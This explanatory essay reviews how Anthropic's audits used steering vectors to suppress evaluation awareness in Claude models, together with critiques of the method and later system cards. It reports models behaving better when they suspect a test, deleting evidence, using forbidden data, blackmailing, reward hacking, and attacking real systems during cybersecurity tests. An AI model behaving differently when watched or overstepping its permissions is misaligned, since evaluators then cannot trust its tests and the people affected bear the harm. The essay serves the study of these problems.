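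Self-ratings may depend on the same text as the direction's score. The models' ratings of their own happiness were associated with their ratings of how happy the assistant seemed (0.39) and how happy the user seemed (0.27). For focus, the association was stronger with the user than with the assistant. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that emotion probes track the emotions of any character in a text. A sad user could therefore lower both the direction's score and the self-rating, whatever the model's own state.

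Agreement between the self-report and the internal direction would be more convincing if the two proxies came from different material. Researchers could build a wellbeing direction from conversations in which users accept or reject the model's work in equally flat language, then measure the model's activations along it before asking any questions. For the self-report, they could let the model choose whether to continue the task, which requires no emotional vocabulary. They could then test both proxies on cheerful rejections and gloomy acceptances, where tone and outcome conflict.

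Researchers would also need to compare the self-report with the guess of an outside reader, such as another model that sees only the transcript. Martorell and Bianchi cite experiments by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which classifiers that saw only the input matched several apparent successes at introspection. If the model's self-reports followed the internal direction more closely than the outside reader's guesses did, the wording of the transcript would be a poor explanation for the agreement between self-report and direction. "Wellbeing" might still be the wrong name, because both could be tracking whether the task was going well.

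## Audits of released models

In September 2025 Anthropic used crude proxies for evaluation awareness to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it was about to release. Donnelly and colleagues could check their methods against a marker they had trained into their model, but Anthropic had nothing similar because the audit was meant to find out how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, the model increasingly remarked during training that a scenario looked like a test. Models that make such remarks rarely go on to misbehave. Auditors could discard every answer that mentions a test and judge the others, but those would still be misleading if the model also recognises tests without saying so.

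### How Anthropic chose the vectors

The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. For each set of prompts, they ranked the autoencoder's components, called features, by how much their average activity had risen. They interpreted a feature from the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Four features that rose strongly on tests for misconduct suggested that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as artificial:

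- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content
- machine-generated text
- AI safety and the rationalist movement, an online community that often discusses AI risk

The "fake or suspicious content" feature rose more than any other on two of the four sets of misconduct tests. On one of those sets, the auditors measured features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the rise. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

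The auditors picked the four features for their meaning, from lists that also included features for punctuation in data files. On one set, the feature that rose second most was for the cautious language AI models use when refusing requests. Training had evidently strengthened caution as well as recognition of tests. It had also weakened features for sinister AI characters, which Anthropic considers a sign that the model's behaviour really had improved.

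A second method exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. If s is Sonnet 4.5's score for a possible next token and s₀ is Sonnet 4's, the exaggerated score is

s + α(s − s₀).

With α = 1, the exaggerated model said more often and sooner that the scenarios were tests. In one example, it did so where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not recognised a test. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be inclined to suspect a test in some cases where it doesn't mention one, but this method can't show whether the suspicion affects its behaviour.

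Training may have made Sonnet 4.5 think of tests more readily without making it better at recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute places models in a simulated AI lab to see whether they sabotage safety research and whether they can distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports that the institute found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked directly, was not unusually good at making this distinction compared with earlier models.

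The auditors chose 14 vectors to suppress: the four features above, six more features on subjects such as fantasy, dreams and tests from God, and four contrast vectors. Each contrast vector was the difference between the last-token activations of just two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Noël's experiments suggest that other wordings could have produced quite different vectors.

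### Misbehaviour before and after suppression

The main test used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before an inspection. The auditors subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. They found suitable strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled answers.

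| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves, one vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, usually 0–5% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors considerably reduced the model's talk of testing in the invented scenarios. As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. This also reduced talk of testing, though by less, and never led to misbehaviour. A disturbance of this size is therefore not enough to make the model misbehave. The control is weaker for the contrast vectors, because the auditors did not scale them to the same length as the features.

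When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of tests, misbehaviour rose from about 0% to 8–9% for the vector with the highest result out of 14, on the test where suppression had the largest effect. People often use this rise to summarise the study, but the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. If all 14 vectors had a true rate of 4% and their results were independent, the highest would typically be 7% or 8%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between a vector at 2% and one at 5% could also easily be chance, though the difference between 0% and 8% probably isn't.

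Recognising the tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Suppressing the most effective vector removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios, but little of it on the sabotage tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and suppressing some vectors made it misbehave more than Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios. Anthropic infers that the rest of the training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

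The auditors also checked whether the features matter without steering. They used 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model, because too few of the final version's answers avoided mentioning tests. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even when measured only on the prompt. This is weak evidence that the model uses the features, because a clumsily written scenario might both look fake and be less tempting. The features would then predict good behaviour without causing it.

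Anthropic also suppressed the vectors during 50 longer audits, in which another model created situations and rated Sonnet 4.5's responses. Suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" vector or the vector contrasting fictional and real scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were well above those of suppressing random features. When the model behaved badly, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

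Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It also emphasised that suppressing any of the vectors never made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

### Which vector shows how the model behaves in real use

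Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that several of the vectors completely eliminated the model's talk of testing but still led to different rates of misbehaviour. If they had also eliminated the model's recognition of tests, those rates should have been about the same. Anthropic suggests that some features may affect whether the model mentions a test and others whether it recognises one.

Experiments on other models support this distinction, since the models still behaved differently in tests after researchers filtered out reasoning that mentioned evaluation. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use more type hints in tests than in deployment. They resampled one model's reasoning until they detected no mention of evaluation, but its use of type hints still differed by 7 percentage points between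 tests and deployment. In a second model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

Different kinds of evaluation awareness may also have different effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. Under every steering condition tried, the model complied with requests 24–46 percentage points more often after remarks of the first kind. Suppressing evaluation awareness could therefore raise compliance if the steering vector mostly removes suspicion about limits, or lower it if the vector mostly removes thoughts about ability.

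The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered a Llama model towards deception, sycophancy and treating a situation as high-stakes. They measured how steering changed the model's perception and whether it produced the behaviour, and found that the two measures can contradict each other.

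Hua adds that Sonnet 4.5 may not misbehave in deployment at all. Hua and colleagues knew how their model organism behaved in deployment, so they could tell when steering had worked. They also computed their steering vector from the model as it was before they trained that behaviour into it, so the vector could not simply contain the behaviour. Anthropic had no independent way to tell whether a vector that produced misbehaviour had revealed Sonnet 4.5's real tendencies or created new ones.

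Real misbehaviour could be more common than the highest rate, which an auditor might take as a cautious estimate. Hua suggests steering at several layers at once or averaging the most effective vectors. Both worked well in the model organism, and either might raise the rate further. Real misbehaviour could also be much rarer, if the most effective vector did something other than remove recognition.

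A developer could choose between vectors using a behaviour that can be measured in real conversations. Suppose a model flatters users about their business plans in 6% of real conversations but only 2% of tests. A vector that raises the rate in tests to about 6% is more likely to reproduce real use than one that raises it to 20%. Matching the flattery rate wouldn't prove that the vector also reproduces the real rate of sabotage, which is probably too rare to check, but a vector that missed the flattery rate badly would be hard to trust.

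### Whether suppression damages judgment

Suppressing a vector might make the model behave badly by making it less careful in general. For example, in the scenario about leaked techniques, Sonnet 4.5 without steering refused to delete the files and gave four ethical reasons. With one contrast vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the matter. Anthropic says that the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test here either, so Anthropic also treats the example as a hint that unspoken recognition of a test matters.

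In another scenario, the model had a strong incentive to train a classifier on private data marked "DO NOT USE". When steering suppressed "fake or suspicious content", the model stated that using the data would break the rules, then used it anyway. It could still recognise the violation, so in this case the steering seems to have changed how much weight it gave the rule.

Hua doubts that the "fake or suspicious content" feature affects refusals mainly through evaluation awareness. A model might refuse because a user seems suspicious, whether or not it treats the conversation as a test. This objection is important because real users can also be suspicious. With the feature suppressed, a model might comply with a fraudulent request that it would refuse in deployment, where the feature is intact.

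Anthropic considered a similar possibility, that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thinks this is unlikely because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to be about ethics. But under Hua's explanation, a later layer could read the feature and increase refusal even if the vector itself doesn't contain refusal, so examining what the vector means can't rule that explanation out.

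The auditors could use a better control than random features by suppressing features for caution or for weighing consequences that are unrelated to tests. If this caused the same misbehaviour, the results for the evaluation vectors would be little evidence about the effect of recognising a test. The auditors could also suppress the evaluation vectors while the model handles real requests that raise ethical problems, with the users' permission. These requests are not tests, so if the model's decisions still became worse, suppressing the vectors would be affecting its judgment directly. The result would be less clear if the model wrongly suspected that some of the requests were tests.

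### The repeat on Claude Opus 4.5

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a similar study with better controls. The auditors gave every vector the same strength, a quarter of the average length of the activations at the middle layer. This was about the strongest steering that rarely made the output strange. They averaged one contrast vector over varied prompts from Hua and colleagues' study, so it depended less on a single wording. They again used random features for comparison, and added tests of sycophancy, helping to deceive users, and biological knowledge.

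Suppressing the vectors again reduced talk of testing, but it changed behaviour less than in Sonnet 4.5:

- In the longer audits, misbehaviour increased modestly. Random features had a similar but weaker effect, so Anthropic attributes part of the increase to the disturbance itself.
- In the tests of research sabotage and of framing someone for crimes, nothing changed. Blackmail became slightly more common with some vectors and not with random features.
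- In the tests of deception and sycophancy, some vectors made the model behave worse and others made it behave better. Random features sometimes had effects of about the same size.
- In the biology test, suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal made no significant difference.

Anthropic ran the biology test to see whether Opus 4.5 was hiding dangerous knowledge, and found no sign that it was. The result also suggests that steering at this strength doesn't badly damage the model's general competence, though a multiple-choice test could miss damage to ethical judgment.

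Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is less salient to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5. That is doubtful, because the final versions of the two models mentioned tests about equally often. The results better fit the idea that evaluation awareness is equally salient to Opus 4.5 but affects its behavior less. Anthropic warns that the studies aren't directly comparable, because their vectors and tests differed.

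A change in training could explain why Opus 4.5 depends less on recognizing tests. Hua notes that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its misconduct tests, but instead trained Opus 4.5 on ordinary conversations in which a user's problem has a convenient but unethical solution. Hua tentatively guesses that Opus 4.5 therefore relies less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Hua also recommends that developers never train on artificial scenarios like those they use for testing, since good results might then show only that the model has learned how to respond to such scenarios.

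Hua would also have liked the auditors to steer at several layers until the model completely stopped mentioning tests. This would make it more likely that they had removed silent recognition too. But Montoya and colleagues' results suggest that auditors would still need a separate measure of recognition.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers the same kinds of steered tests and adds an estimate of how often the model recognises a test without saying so. The auditors also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and examined emotion-related features when the model had difficulty reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published the same month, has no section on steering. Anthropic considered that model less capable overall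 than Opus 4.6 and tested its alignment somewhat less extensively.

For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic monitored internal features during training as well as before release. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and tracked features for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Monitoring at this scale can show when a property first appears, but it depends heavily on the features' names. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the auditors again looked for unspoken evaluation awareness and tested whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

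By June, the cards included claims about what models are aware of while they act. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. A feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model judges its action to be wrong, or because the text contains commands common in accounts of wrongdoing. Comparing the feature's activity on the same commands with and without the user's permission would help to distinguish these explanations.

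The same card distinguishes recognising a test from reasoning about being graded. This is useful because a model could reason about its score in training without suspecting a test of its ethics. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that published a guide to the card, about 24% of training episodes on easily exploited coding tasks showed hidden awareness of grading, but only 6% involved active exploitation. The company reports that this awareness affected how the model presented its work (it hedged more, for example) but not the code itself. If so, a proxy for awareness of grading would give different results depending on whether researchers looked for its effects in the code or in the model's description of it.

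Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Probes alone could not have shown the size of those effects.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these audits work. Claude's weights are private, so independent researchers can't repeat the steering. Nguyen, Nayan, Donnelly and their colleagues all studied open models that were already public, and none of them was deciding whether to release one. In November 2025 Hua guessed that Anthropic was doing a lot more alignment testing than all other labs combined, but alignment testing includes much more than internal audits. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with those of OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, without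 testing the models. Comparisons like this would be more useful if every developer reported which vectors it had tried, how it chose their strength, and the results for all of them instead of only the most striking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties in that model. By September, however, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests rather than a finding about a model's internals.

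In those incidents, Claude models attacked real systems after being told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's defence was that the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. Hua objects that "we do not have reliable science that determines what a model 'believes'", and suspects that the models adopted whatever belief let them continue with the task. Hua asks whether Anthropic tried steering the models towards treating the situation as real, or inserting a sentence such as "Wait, this looks like the real world" into their reasoning, to see whether the attacks stopped.

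Hua's experiment would intervene on much the same property as the 2025 audit, but the expected effect is the opposite. In the invented scenarios, making Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to suspect a test sometimes made it behave worse. In the cybersecurity incidents, if Anthropic's explanation is right, making a model less inclined to think it was in a simulation should have made it behave better. One of the models scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
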